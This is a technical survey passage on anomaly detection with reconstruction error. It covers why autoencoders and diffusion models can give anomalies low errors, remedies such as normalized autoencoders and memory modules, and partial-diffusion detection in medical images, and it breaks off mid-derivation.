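Most autoencoders in use are nonlinear, but many use ReLU units throughout. The last row of the table shows the effect of one such unit. The unit stays active on the positive side however large the input becomes, so the network still behaves like the linear one there. On the negative side it switches off and the output stays at (0, 0), so the error grows with the size of the input.

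Within any region of input space where the same ReLU units are active, a ReLU network is a linear map plus a constant. The network has finitely many units, so it has finitely many of these regions. An input that moves outwards in a straight line therefore eventually crosses its last region boundary, and the network is linear along the rest of the line.

Being linear is not enough to make the copy good. Let the input be $p + tu$, where $u$ is the direction of travel and $t$ the distance, and let the output be $q + tv$. The error is then

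$$\frac{1}{n}\lVert (p - q) + t(u - v) \rVert^2 ,$$

which stays small for large $t$ only if $v$ matches $u$ almost exactly. With two coordinates, a mismatch of 1% costs an error of about 0.5 by the time the input has travelled 100 units. Training can produce a close match if the last linear piece begins inside the data, because the network had to copy normal points there. If the piece begins farther out, the match is a matter of luck.

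Bouman and Heskes prove that ReLU networks fail in this way for data on a diagonal. Beyond that case, they offer linearity only as an intuitive explanation, supported by plots of small networks. They trained autoencoders that compress each point to a single number, using 100 points from a round cluster and, separately, 100 points scattered about a parabola. In both cases, a zone of near-perfect reconstruction extended in a straight line well past the data. For the cluster, the error in that zone was lower than in much of the area the normal points occupied. A deeper network trained on the parabola did the same.

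They also tried sigmoid units, whose output levels off at both ends. An autoencoder built from them stopped reconstructing inputs soon after the last normal point, as a detector should. But sigmoid units make deep networks hard to train, so few current networks use them in every layer. Image autoencoders often have a single sigmoid at the output to keep pixel values between 0 and 1. That range excludes inputs like (100, 100), so the question for images is whether unfamiliar combinations of ordinary pixel values also produce low errors.

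### Constructed anomalies among handwritten digits

To test this, Bouman and Heskes trained a small convolutional autoencoder on MNIST with a code of only two numbers. That is far too narrow for an identity mapping, so any copied anomaly must have another explanation. It also made it possible to search the code space completely. They laid a grid over the space, decoded each grid point into an image, passed that image through the autoencoder, and recorded the error.

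In one experiment, the normal data were the digits 4, 5 and 7. An area of low error lay well outside the region of normal codes, at (−4.2, −5.2). The image decoded from that point shares some strokes with the training digits but does not resemble any of them. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any normal digit was 8.47. In another experiment, with the digits 0 and 1, the lowest error lay where the two groups of codes meet. The image decoded there mixes a 0 and a 1. Its error was 0.022, while the lowest error on any normal digit was 1.61. A detector that uses reconstruction error would rank both images as more normal than every digit in the training set.

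These figures are probably sums over the 784 pixels, although Bouman and Heskes define the error as an average. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an average could not exceed 1. If all four figures are on the same scale, the errors of the constructed images are about 600 and 70 times smaller than that of the best-reconstructed normal digit.

Those ratios overstate the problem in one respect. A code of two numbers is too small to describe a handwritten digit well, so even the best-reconstructed normal digit has a fairly large error. The decoder generates each constructed image, so the autoencoder copies it almost perfectly whenever the encoder maps it back to roughly the code that produced it. A wider code would reduce the errors on normal digits and narrow the gap, but it could also let the autoencoder copy more unfamiliar images.

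Not every low-error area was a fault. In the experiment with 0 and 1, an area at the edge of the 1s decoded to a steeply slanted 1, which a user would want the detector to accept.

The problem did not always appear. It depended on the digits chosen as normal data and on the random seed, the number that fixes the network's starting weights. In some runs, a region of low error vanished after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. Two autoencoders with the same design, the same data and almost the same training loss may therefore miss different anomalies, and tests on normal data cannot reveal which ones. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for constructed anomalies before relying on a detector. For codes too large to search with a grid, they suggest adjusting a code step by step in whatever direction lowers the error.

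Because these images came from a deliberate search, they show that the autoencoder has a blind spot but not that real anomalies will fall into it. An attacker who chooses the inputs can exploit the blind spot by running the same search. For faults such as scratched parts or dropped cables, evidence that the blind spot matters has to come from anomalies that nobody constructed.

### Blind spots that nobody searched for

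*Reconstruction Error-based Anomaly Detection with Few Outlying Examples* (Angiulli, Fassetti and Ferragina, 2023) reports results for a standard autoencoder with the digit 8 as normal data. Reconstruction error separated most other digits from the 8s well, with AUROCs from 0.886 for the 9s to 0.991 for the 0s. For the 1s, however, the AUROC was 0.278, which means that a random 1 had a lower error than a random 8 about 72% of the time. Part of the reason may be that almost any network can easily reconstruct a single stroke, whatever data it was trained on.

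Yoon and colleagues trained models on nine of the ten digits, treated the tenth as the anomaly, and repeated this for each digit. A plain autoencoder's AUROC averaged 0.677. It was 0.902 when the 8s were left out of training, but 0.542 for the 7s, 0.537 for the 9s and 0.131 for the 1s. Yoon and colleagues suggest that the network can assemble a missing digit from parts of the others. For example, a 4 laid over a 7 looks much like a 9.

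One test of this idea used two kinds of artificial image. One was a digit with its top or bottom half blanked out, and the other joined the upper part of one digit to the lower part of a different one. Both kinds contain only familiar parts but are wrong as a whole. For an autoencoder trained on all ten digits, the AUROC was 0.523 on the half digits and 0.761 on the joined ones. The network seems to reconstruct each part separately, regardless of whether the parts belong together. This plausibly explains many real failures too, since a cable in the wrong socket also consists of familiar parts.

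Autoencoders can also have low errors on points between clusters of normal data. Suppose the normal points form two groups on a diagonal, one around (0, 0) and one around (10, 10), and the code is a single number. The best line through both groups also passes through (5, 5), so a linear autoencoder reconstructs that point exactly even though no normal point is near it. A nonlinear decoder can produce a curve instead of a line, but its output still changes continuously with the code, so it has to cross the gap as the code moves from one group's values to the other's. Yoon and colleagues plotted the errors for two separate patches of points and found that some outliers midway between the patches had smaller errors than some normal points inside them. The mixture of 0 and 1 that Bouman and Heskes found is probably the same effect in images.

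Gaps like this are common because "normal" often covers several distinct situations. A robot that inspects two types of gauge has two clusters of normal views, and training does not penalize its autoencoder for accurately reconstructing the views in between.

Labelled anomalies are often unavailable, but even a few can be used to train an autoencoder not to copy anomalies. Angiulli and colleagues trained theirs to return normal images unchanged and labelled anomalies as photographic negatives. With the 8s as normal data and 100 labelled examples of 1, 3, 5 and 9, the AUROC on the 1s rose from 0.278 to 0.985. It also rose for digits with no labelled examples. For the 7s, it rose from 0.928 to 0.992.

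### Normalized autoencoders

Yoon and colleagues found a way to penalise low error outside the data without any labelled anomalies. They treat the reconstruction error as the basis of a probability distribution over all possible inputs:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{\Omega}\exp\!\left(-\frac{e(x)}{T}\right), \qquad \Omega = \int \exp\!\left(-\frac{e(x)}{T}\right)dx.$$

An input with a low error has a high probability. The constant $T$ sets the scale, and $\Omega$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Training then maximizes the probability of the normal data, which is the same as minimizing

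$$\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{normal}}[e(x)] + \log \Omega .$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second, which is new, grows when the network has low error anywhere, including where there is no normal data.

Suppose there are only four possible inputs, one of them normal, and $T = 1$. An identity mapping has an error of 0 on all four, so $\Omega = 4$ and the loss is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. Another network has an error of 0 on the normal input and 3 on the rest, so its $\Omega$ is about 1.15 and its loss about 0.14. Normalized training therefore strongly favours the second network, while ordinary training scores both equally because both copy the normal input perfectly.

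There are too many possible images to sum over, so each training step lowers the error on a batch of normal images and raises it on a batch sampled from $p$, made up of images that the current network reconstructs well. Sampling starts from a random or previously used code, moves it towards lower error with some noise added, decodes it, and then adjusts the resulting image in the same way. Bouman and Heskes used a similar search to expose blind spots, but here the search runs throughout training, which raises the error on each blind spot it finds.

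On the test with a missing digit, the improvement was large for the cases that had gone worst:

| Missing digit | AUROC, plain autoencoder | AUROC, normalized autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.131 | 0.919 |
| 4 | 0.661 | 0.949 |
| 7 | 0.542 | 0.975 |
| 9 | 0.537 | 0.934 |
| Average of all ten | 0.677 | 0.955 |

The two autoencoders had the same architecture, so the difference comes from their training. This is good evidence that the plain autoencoder failed because nothing discouraged it from copying outliers, not because reconstruction error is useless in principle.

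Training a normalized autoencoder is slower than training a plain one, because each update needs dozens of sampling steps. One pass through MNIST took ten minutes on a Tesla V100 graphics processor, and Yoon and colleagues made 50 passes, which took about eight hours. Scoring a new image takes no more computation than with a plain autoencoder. The method also needs careful tuning. In shorter runs with the 9s missing, the AUROC was 0.945 when 50 passes of ordinary training came first and 0.552 without them. When they stopped confining the codes to the surface of a sphere, the AUROC fell from 0.957 to 0.662. With a code of eight numbers, the plain autoencoder scored 0.825 and the normalized one 0.723, but the normalized one did much better at every code size from 16 up.

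The CMS Collaboration ran into further trouble when it applied the method to its jets. The training loss is the average error on normal data minus the average error on sampled data. Once the network can no longer lower the first average, it can still reduce the loss by raising the second, and the errors then grow without limit. A modified loss that is lowest when the two averages are equal stopped this, but late in training the AUROC began to fall again. The region of low error had spread beyond the normal data while the averages stayed equal, so the loss did not reveal the problem. The physicists could have stopped in time only by checking against known anomalies, which would defeat the purpose of training without them.

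The collaboration then compared where the two sets of points lie, as well as how large their errors are. They used the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. This distance rose sharply when the region of low error spread, so they made it the training loss and called the result a Wasserstein normalized autoencoder. Training no longer diverged, and detection was best when the loss was lowest. The new model separated the dark-matter jets at least as well as the earlier normalized versions, while the plain autoencoder had performed at chance. It did so even when every hidden layer was wider than the input, which shows that a penalty outside the data can replace the bottleneck people usually rely on.

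Calculating the distance takes about 90% of the time for each batch, and training can be up to ten times slower than for the original normalized autoencoder. The number of measurements, $d$, is a harder limit, because the gap between a sample and the distribution it came from shrinks no faster than $n^{-1/d}$ as the number of points $n$ grows. Halving that gap takes at least 256 times as many points for the eight jet measurements, and $2^{784}$ times as many for the pixels of an MNIST digit. The collaboration suggests avoiding this problem with an approximation that averages one-dimensional distances, but it reports results only for eight measurements.

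Both versions change how an autoencoder learns, so neither could fix the gauge detector while its tokenizer stays frozen. Retraining the tokenizer on its original broad video would not help much, because normalized training keeps the error low wherever training data are plentiful, which may include frames with glare. The engineer would have to train a normalized autoencoder on normal gauge videos alone, and video frames have far more dimensions than any data in these experiments.

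### Memory modules

Another remedy leaves the loss almost unchanged and restricts what reaches the decoder. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly*, add a memory of $N$ stored codes $m_1, \dots, m_N$, which the network learns along with its other weights. The encoder's code $z$ serves only to look up similar entries. The decoder receives a weighted mixture of them,

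$$\hat{z} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i m_i ,$$

where the weights are positive, add up to one, and are larger for entries that point in a similar direction to $z$. Since the entries come from normal data, the reconstruction of an anomaly should look normal and differ visibly from the input.

A mixture of many entries might still come close to an anomaly's code. Gong and colleagues therefore set all weights below a small cutoff to zero and rescale the rest, so only a few entries contribute. They stored 100 entries in total for MNIST and 500 for small colour photographs.

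This prevents failures like the one at (100, 100), because a mixture with positive weights that add up to one always lies within the range of the stored codes. It gives less protection between clusters. The mixture can be half of a stored 0 and half of a stored 1, and the decoder may turn it into the kind of blend that Bouman and Heskes found.

The memory can also make normal inputs harder to reconstruct, because they have to pass through it too. If an unusual but acceptable part has no good match among the stored codes, its error rises just as an anomaly's does. *Improving unsupervised anomaly localization by applying multi-scale memories to autoencoders* (2020) describes the memory as greatly weakening the model's ability to represent its data, and proposes separate memories for coarse and fine detail to recover some of that ability. Bouman and Heskes also object to the loss of reconstruction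 quality and to the extra work of training and tuning.

Cai and colleagues' comparison on medical images suggests that adding a memory module is not always worthwhile. With codes of 16 numbers, the module raised the AUROC from 0.675 to 0.696 on one set of chest X-rays and from 0.564 to 0.569 on another. It lowered the AUROC on two sets of brain scans, from 0.859 to 0.826 on one and from 0.826 to 0.639 on the other. The last figure varied a good deal between training runs, but the plain autoencoder was still clearly better on that set.

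## What the size of a reconstruction error measures

An anomaly can have a low reconstruction error because the model has learned to copy inputs far from its training data. Even a model without that flaw can give anomalies low errors, because some inputs, probably including the handwritten 1s, are easier to reconstruct than others. The size of an error therefore depends on how hard an input is to reconstruct as well as how unfamiliar it is.

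### Difficulty and mismatch

Javid and colleagues separate these two influences for a diffusion model. Let $p$ be the distribution of the normal data and $q$ that of the anomalies. The denoiser with the smallest mean squared error estimates the clean input $x$ from a noisy input $x_t$ by averaging all the clean inputs that could have produced $x_t$, weighted by their probability given $x_t$. That average depends on the distribution of clean inputs, so the best denoiser for normal data, $D_p$, differs from the best denoiser for anomalies, $D_q$. A detector built from normal data can at best learn $D_p$, but $D_q$ is useful for the analysis.

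When the detector applies $D_p$ to an anomaly, its mistake has two parts:

$$x - D_p(x_t) = \big(x - D_q(x_t)\big) + \big(D_q(x_t) - D_p(x_t)\big).$$

The next step is to square both sides and average over anomalies and noise. The cross term disappears, because $D_q(x_t)$ is the average of the anomalies that could lie behind $x_t$, so the first bracket averages to zero for every $x_t$. Only the two squares remain. Subtracting the average error on normal data gives the gap between the two groups:

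$$\Delta = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\lVert x - D_q(x_t)\rVert^2 - \mathbb{E}_p\lVert x - D_p(x_t)\rVert^2}_{\text{difference in difficulty}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\lVert D_q(x_t) - D_p(x_t)\rVert^2}_{\text{mismatch}}$$

The first term compares the groups' errors when each is denoised by the best denoiser for that group. It is negative if the anomalies are easier to denoise. The mismatch term is the extra error from using the wrong denoiser on the anomalies, and it cannot be negative because it is an average of squares. Reconstruction error ranks the groups correctly on average only if $\Delta$ is positive.

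For example, suppose each input is a single number and the noise has variance 1. Normal inputs and anomalies are both Gaussian with mean 0, but normal inputs have variance 4 and anomalies have variance 0.25. The best denoiser for a group with variance $v$ multiplies the noisy number by $v/(v+1)$, and its average error is also $v/(v+1)$. So $D_p$ multiplies by 0.8 and has an average error of 0.80 on normal inputs, while $D_q$ multiplies by 0.2 and has an average error of 0.20 on anomalies.

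The detector uses $D_p$ for every input. On an anomaly, its error is $x - 0.8(x + \epsilon) = 0.2x - 0.8\epsilon$, with a mean square of $0.04 \times 0.25 + 0.64 = 0.65$. This is lower than the 0.80 for normal inputs. The difference in difficulty is $0.20 - 0.80 = -0.60$. The two denoisers differ by $0.6x_t$, and $x_t$ has variance 1.25 for anomalies, so the mismatch is $0.36 \times 1.25 = 0.45$. The difference in difficulty and the mismatch add up to $-0.15$, which equals the gap $0.65 - 0.80$.

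Averaged over noise, the score of an input $x$ is $0.04x^2 + 0.64$. This depends only on the input's distance from zero, and the anomalies are closer to zero than most normal inputs, so the AUROC is about 0.16. More training would not help, since $D_p$ is already the best possible denoiser for the normal data.

If the anomalies are centred on 3 instead of 0, they are as easy to denoise as before, so the first term is still −0.60, but the mismatch rises to 0.81. Their average error becomes 1.01, and the AUROC is about 0.85.

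Javid and colleagues give a more general version for Gaussian data in many dimensions. If the anomalies have the same mean as the normal data and vary less in some directions and no more in any other, their average error is lower at every noise level. If the anomalies have the same spread as the normal data but rotated, their average error is never lower. Blur reduces variation in fine detail, so blurred images may often be easier to reconstruct than sharp ones. This could have lowered the errors for some anomalies in the gauge experiment, although Ho and colleagues did not measure it.

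The amount of noise can also determine whether normal inputs or anomalies have larger errors. Suppose half the normal inputs equal −1, half equal 1, and the anomaly is 0. Under heavy noise, the denoiser cannot distinguish inputs that came from −1 from those that came from 1, so it always estimates something close to 0. The error is then almost 1 for normal inputs and almost 0 for the anomaly. Under light noise, it can distinguish them and its estimate is close to −1 or 1, so normal inputs have errors near 0 and the anomaly has an error near 1. Javid and colleagues prove the corresponding result for normal data on two parallel sheets with anomalies halfway between them. The anomaly's low error under heavy noise is the diffusion counterpart of the low errors that autoencoders can have between clusters of normal data.

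### House numbers among photographs

The most striking inversions in the experiments involve pictures of house numbers. The table shows AUROCs for reconstruction error alone and for DUO's combined score, which adds a second measurement of the same diffusion model. Each test used 500 normal images and 500 anomalies.

| Normal data | Anomalies | Reconstruction error | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
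| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 0.148 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | House numbers | 0.122 | 0.839 |
| Celebrity faces | House numbers | 0.558 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.994 | 0.994 |
| House numbers | Celebrity faces | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Average of all twelve pairings | | 0.704 | 0.897 |

With CIFAR-10 photographs as the normal data, a random house number had a lower reconstruction error than a random photograph about 85% of the time. With house numbers as the normal data, reconstruction error separated the same two collections almost perfectly. House numbers are easier to denoise than photographs, which can explain both results. Their lower error hurts the detector when they are the anomalies and helps it when they are the normal data.

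Swapping which collection the model trains on gives a rough test of how much a score depends on an image's difficulty. If the score depended only on the image and not on the training data, the two AUROCs would add up to 1. Perfect detection in both directions would give 2. For CIFAR-10 and house numbers the sum is 1.14, so training on one collection instead of the other changed the ranking very little. For CIFAR-10 and celebrity faces the AUROCs are 0.827 and 0.996, which add up to 1.82, so the error there depends much more on what the model learned.

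Javid and colleagues also measured the two terms directly for the two most inverted pairings. They used a denoiser trained on house numbers as a stand-in for $D_q$, which a real detector would not have. House numbers had a lower error under that denoiser than photographs had under theirs, so the difference in difficulty was negative. The mismatch offset only 18% to 51% of that difference, depending on the noise level, compared with 75% in the one-dimensional example. Trained denoisers only approximate the best possible ones, so the two terms need not add up exactly to the observed gap. Their sum came within 1.3% of it at low noise and within 8.3% at every level tested. This is good evidence that difficulty caused the inversion in these two pairings.

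Reversing the score would not fix the problem, because most of the other pairings are already ordered correctly. Whether a pairing is inverted also depends on how the detector computes the error. DDPM-OOD, which also uses reconstruction errors, reached AUROCs of 0.944 and 0.870 on the two pairings that DUO's reconstruction error inverts. But with ImageNet photographs at 64 × 64 pixels as normal data, its AUROC on house numbers was only 0.208.

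The second measurement in DUO's combined score is sensitivity, meaning how strongly a layer inside the denoiser responds to small changes in its input. In the example with normal inputs at −1 and 1, a noisy input near 0 could have come from either side. A small change to it therefore changes the denoiser's estimate a lot, so sensitivity is high where the anomaly lies. DUO nudges the noisy image in 32 random directions, records how one layer responds, and adds up the strength of the three strongest patterns of response. It chooses the layer and the weight of each measurement using rotated and flipped copies of normal images in place of real anomalies.

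Most of the improvement comes from sensitivity, which had an average AUROC of 0.856 on its own. Adding reconstruction error raised the average to 0.897 but lowered some results. For house numbers among CIFAR-100 photographs, the AUROC fell from 0.899 to 0.839. For celebrity faces among CIFAR-100 photographs, reconstruction error alone was better, at 0.697 against 0.544. Rotated images are evidently an imperfect guide for weighting the two measurements.

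### The same inversion in likelihoods

Researchers had already found this kind of inversion in likelihood, the probability density that many generative models can estimate for an input. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) reported that models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave images of house numbers a higher likelihood than the photographs, even though a low likelihood seems the most natural sign of an anomaly.

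The same thing happens in the one-dimensional example. The log-likelihood of an input under the normal distribution is a constant minus $x^2/8$, so it is highest at zero, where the anomalies cluster. Since the reconstruction error also depends only on $x^2$, the two scores rank all inputs in the same order and have the same AUROC of 0.16.

In *Input Complexity and Out-of-distribution Detection with Likelihood-based Generative Models* (2020), Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues proposed image complexity as a cause, since simple images tend to get a high likelihood whatever the model was trained on. They estimated each image's complexity from its compressed file size and used the estimate to correct the likelihood. Other researchers have looked for the cause in the geometry of high-dimensional densities.

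In Javid and colleagues' comparison, which used likelihoods from diffusion models, the correction made little difference to the average AUROC, which was 0.576 with it and 0.584 without it. This is not a strong test of the idea, because the uncorrected likelihoods were close to chance on the house-number pairings (0.545 and 0.481 with the two sets of photographs as normal data), so there was no large inversion to correct.

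Reconstruction error can be corrected in a similar way, because difficulty also varies within the normal data. *ARES* (2022) shows that the distribution of errors on real normal data depends on where an input's code lies. Its method therefore compares each input's error with those of its nearest neighbours among the codes. Suppose gauges against a plain wall usually have an error of 1 and gauges in front of pipework an error of 5. An error of 3 is unremarkable overall, but it is three times the usual value for a gauge against a plain wall. The method also accounts for how densely normal codes surround the input's code. In tests on a range of real datasets, it did significantly better than plain reconstruction error.

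This kind of correction needs neighbours that are about as hard to reconstruct as the image being scored. A simple anomaly among complex photographs may have none, so its low error could still look normal.

### How much a gauge needle counts

Mean squared error also weights all pixels equally, so a feature contributes to the error in proportion to its area and the square of its contrast, regardless of how important it is.

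Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a gauge needle covers 0.5% of the image and differs from the dial by 0.5. If the reconstruction leaves the needle out, the mean squared error rises by $0.005 \times 0.5^2 = 0.00125$. If it draws the needle where it doesn't overlap the correct position, the pixels are wrong in both places and the error rises by 0.0025. Making the whole image 0.05 too bright would add the same amount. A reconstruction that shows the wrong reading can therefore have the same error as one that is slightly too bright.

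An extra 0.0025 is easier to detect when the errors of normal images vary less. If those errors range from 0.005 to 0.015 because some backgrounds are busier than others, a detector would usually miss the increase. The increase would stand out with the Cosmos tokenizer, whose average error on NVIDIA's test videos corresponds to about 0.0007 on this scale, but a tokenizer that accurate is unlikely to misplace the needle.

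The same weighting applies during training. If a model always outputs a feature's average value, the resulting error equals the feature's variance. Suppose the overall brightness of the gauge images has a standard deviation of 0.2. Failing to learn brightness then adds 0.04 to the error, while failing to learn the needle's position adds only about 0.00125, or 32 times less. A model with limited capacity will therefore reduce its loss more by learning brightness.

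Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, tested what this weighting leaves out. They used PCA to rank the directions of variation in the images from highest to lowest variance, kept only some of those directions in every image, and trained a classifier on the result. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, the classifier reached 45% test accuracy with the highest-variance directions, which held 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with the lowest-variance directions, which held only 20%. (The two sets overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100%.) The information that identifies the object in a photograph thus seems to lie largely in variation that contributes little to the pixel error. A classifier can amplify these small differences, but squared error counts them at their original size.

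They also followed several autoencoders through training. The autoencoders learned the high-variance part first and the low-variance part exponentially more slowly. A one-layer linear model shows why. Gradient descent shrinks the model's error along each direction at a rate proportional to the variance in that direction. If one step halves the error along a high-variance direction, it removes only 0.5% of the error along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. After ten steps, 0.1% of the original error remains along the first direction and 95% along the second.

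An autoencoder that has not yet learned the faint features reconstructs them poorly in both normal and anomalous images, so the error from those features does little to distinguish the two.

In another experiment, Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on photographs of ten kinds of object. One autoencoder in each pair was also trained to classify the photographs from their codes. The two could have the same reconstruction error on both training and test images, yet the accuracy of a classifier using their codes ranged from about 50% to almost 90%. An autoencoder with a low average error may therefore not have captured what the objects are.

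These results do not apply to every kind of image. Balestriero and LeCun found an exception for images without a background, where reconstruction and classification mostly depend on the same features. Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza (2026), in *Handwritten Text Recognition Lives in the High-Pixel Variance Subspace*, repeated the procedure on six collections of handwritten lines in five languages and found a complete reversal. A text recognizer trained on the high-variance part did almost as well as one trained on full images, once that part held more than a small share of the variance. A recognizer trained on the low-variance part failed almost completely, however much variance it contained. This makes sense because nearly all the variation in a line of handwriting comes from the strokes.

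*Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares learning by reconstruction with joint embedding, which trains a model to give similar codes to altered copies of the same image. In its mathematical analysis of linear models, reconstruction is preferable if the irrelevant features are weak, and joint embedding if they are strong. This fits both results. Balestriero co-wrote the paper, so it is a refinement of the original argument and not an independent check.

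None of these three papers tested anomaly detection, but they suggest that success with handwritten digits is a poor guide to success with photographs, because the strokes that distinguish one digit from another make up most of the pixel variance in digit images. A close-up of a gauge with a plain dial may be more like handwriting, and a gauge in a cluttered plant more like TinyImageNet. An engineer could test this by filtering the gauge images in the same way and checking which part lets a classifier recognize bad views.

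### Why reconstruction error often works

Reconstruction error still often detects anomalies, and the decomposition suggests one reason. The difference in difficulty cannot fall below minus the average error on normal data, because the anomalies' own error cannot be negative, but the mismatch can grow without limit. In the one-dimensional example, the difference in difficulty cannot go below −0.80, while the mismatch grows with the square of the distance between the two groups. Anomalies centred on 10 have an average error of 4.65, nearly six times that of normal inputs. This argument assumes the best possible denoiser, but a trained network may behave quite differently far from its training data, as the autoencoders with out-of-bounds reconstruction did.

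In *Anomaly scores for generative models*, Šmídl, Bím and Pevný (2019) try to explain why reconstruction error gives good results despite its weak theoretical basis. They start from the common assumption that normal data lie close to a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the input. An ideal autoencoder would project any input to the nearest point on that surface, so the reconstruction error would be the squared distance from the surface, and inputs far from it would have high errors.

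They also connect the error with likelihood. Let $x'$ be the point on the surface that corresponds to the input $x$. If the remaining difference is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the likelihood is the product of two factors, and its negative logarithm is a sum:

$$-\log p(x) = -\log p(x') + \frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}.$$

The first term measures how rare the point $x'$ is among normal data, and the second is the reconstruction error on a different scale. If $x'$ is about equally rare for anomalies and normal inputs, ranking them by the error alone gives almost the same order as ranking them by the full likelihood. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) similarly notes that, under certain assumptions, a high error indicates a region where data are rare.

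Reconstruction error fails when detecting an anomaly depends on its rarity. For the linear autoencoder that copied (100, 100) exactly, the second term is zero, so only the first could reveal the anomaly. Šmídl and colleagues argue that training data determine the surface only where there are data, so nothing guarantees a high error elsewhere. They attribute earlier successes to "sheer luck that anomalies avoided such areas."

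Reconstruction error may detect random disturbances by more than luck. Suppose an input has 1,000 measurements, and normal data can vary in only 100 directions around any given point. On average, 90% of the squared length of a disturbance in a random direction then lies outside those 100 directions, so the disturbance moves the input away from the surface on which normal data lies. Static from a faulty sensor would usually have this effect. Anomalies made of familiar parts, such as a cable in the wrong socket, are far from random, so this argument gives much less reason to expect a high error for them.

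Šmídl and colleagues propose using both terms as the score. On ten tabular datasets, the combined score had a higher AUROC than reconstruction error on all ten when they used labelled anomalies to choose each model's settings, and on nine when they used none. They tested only anomalies that earlier work had graded as easy, so the results are weak evidence of how the combined score performs on difficult ones. Adding the first term also cannot correct an inversion that the full likelihood shares, as in the one-dimensional example.

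*Comparison of Anomaly Detectors* (Škvára, Franců and colleagues, 2020), a larger study from the same group, tests where autoencoders do well, using more than 1.3 million models trained on 40 tabular and 6 image datasets. It distinguishes statistical anomalies, which lie where normal data are rare, from semantic anomalies, which differ only in the feature the user cares about. Suppose a detector learns from pictures of birds, most of them against the sky. A bird on grass is a statistical anomaly because the background fills most of the picture, so the detector may flag it even though the user would call it normal. An aeroplane against the sky is a semantic anomaly, and the detector may miss it because most of the picture looks like the training pictures.

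On image datasets of digits, clothing and industrial products with statistical anomalies, two kinds of variational autoencoder had the best average ranks, but their lead over most other methods was not statistically significant. Other methods came first on CIFAR-10 and house numbers, which were classed as semantic. When no anomalies were available for choosing the settings, a network trained to map normal data into a small sphere did best, and methods based on distances to normal inputs also did well.

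The comparison supports autoencoders as detectors more than it supports plain reconstruction error, because the anomaly score was one of the settings that varied between models. Škvára and colleagues also sorted the datasets into the two kinds by looking at the images, though they report that the detectors' results supported the split.

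## How much of an anomaly survives a diffusion model's reconstruction

The split into difficulty and mismatch describes the error of a single denoising estimate, but many diffusion-based detectors denoise in several steps. Part of an anomaly can pass from each step to the next, and the leak is the share that reaches the final reconstruction. If the leak is 0, the reconstruction looks normal, and comparing it with the input shows the anomaly at full strength. The comparison shows less of the anomaly as the leak grows, and none of it when the leak is 1.

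### Detection by partial diffusion

Wyatt, Leach and colleagues (*AnoDDPM*, 2022) developed the multi-step procedure, called partial diffusion, to find tumours in brain scans. They trained a diffusion model only on healthy scans. They then added noise to each test scan up to step 250 of 1,000, denoised it step by step, and squared the difference between the result and the original at every pixel. The noise should hide the tumour but leave enough of the scan visible for the model to restore the rest of that patient's anatomy.

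With ordinary Gaussian noise, the pixel errors had an AUROC of only 0.60 on scans of 22 brains with tumours. Wyatt and colleagues explain that Gaussian noise is equally strong at every spatial scale, while images have most of their strength in broad, slowly varying structure. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 at each pixel and a tumour differs from its surroundings by 0.5, the tumour can't be reliably detected from any single pixel. But averaged over a patch of 20 × 20 pixels, the noise falls to about 0.05, a tenth of the tumour's contrast, so the denoiser can still detect the tumour and restore it. When they switched to simplex noise, which forms smooth blotches of many sizes, the AUROC rose to 0.86.

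### Too little noise or too much

The amount of noise is hard to choose because the noise that removes an anomaly also removes normal detail. *InvAD* (Sakai, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how strong noise corrupts normal regions and causes false alarms, while weak noise lets the model reconstruct the anomaly too well.

*Diffusion Models for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Fetal Brain Ultrasound* (2024) measures this trade-off. With Gaussian noise up to step 50, the model copied healthy scans most accurately, but the AUROC was 0.435, slightly worse than chance. Noise levels of 250 and above raised the AUROC to as much as 0.638 but made the copies of healthy scans less accurate. Wyatt and colleagues found that with Gaussian noise up to step 750, the model produced a completely different brain.

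No single noise level suits every anomaly. Two large tumours in the *AnoDDPM* experiments needed very different amounts of noise, so the size of an anomaly doesn't determine the best level. *GLAD* (2024) chooses the denoising step separately for each image, which takes extra time. *Mask, Stitch, and Re-Sample* (2023) attributes both missed types of anomaly and badly restored healthy tissue to poor control over the noise.

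Random noise also adds errors. Chatterjee, Sivakumar and Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *Group Equivariant Diffusion for Anomaly Detection in Computational Cytology*, used partial diffusion to look for abnormal blood and bone-marrow cells. They found that the same cell's score changed when they rotated or flipped its picture, so some of the variation in scores had nothing to do with disease. Averaging the scores over all eight orientations, with the noise rotated along with the cell, raised the AUROC from 0.633 to 0.684 on bone-marrow cells but lowered it from 0.694 to 0.678 on blood cells. Neither detector was good even after averaging.

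### What each denoising step passes on

Zhang's analysis in *SurvAD* makes it possible to calculate how much of an anomaly gets through. It covers deterministic samplers, which add no fresh noise between steps. Let $z = z_n + d$ be the code of the test image, where $z_n$ is the code it would have without the anomaly and $d$ is the anomaly's contribution. At step $k$ the sampler holds a noisy state $x_k$ with signal scale $\alpha_k$ and noise scale $\beta_k$, and the denoiser's estimate of the clean code is $\hat z_k$. The sampler works out how much noise this estimate implies, and then builds a less noisy state from the two:

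$$\hat\epsilon_k = \frac{x_k - \alpha_k \hat z_k}{\beta_k}, \qquad x_{k+1} = \alpha_{k+1}\hat z_k + \beta_{k+1}\hat\epsilon_k .$$

Write $\sigma_k = \beta_k/\alpha_k$ for the ratio of noise to signal. Substituting the left equation into the right one and dividing by $\alpha_{k+1}$ gives

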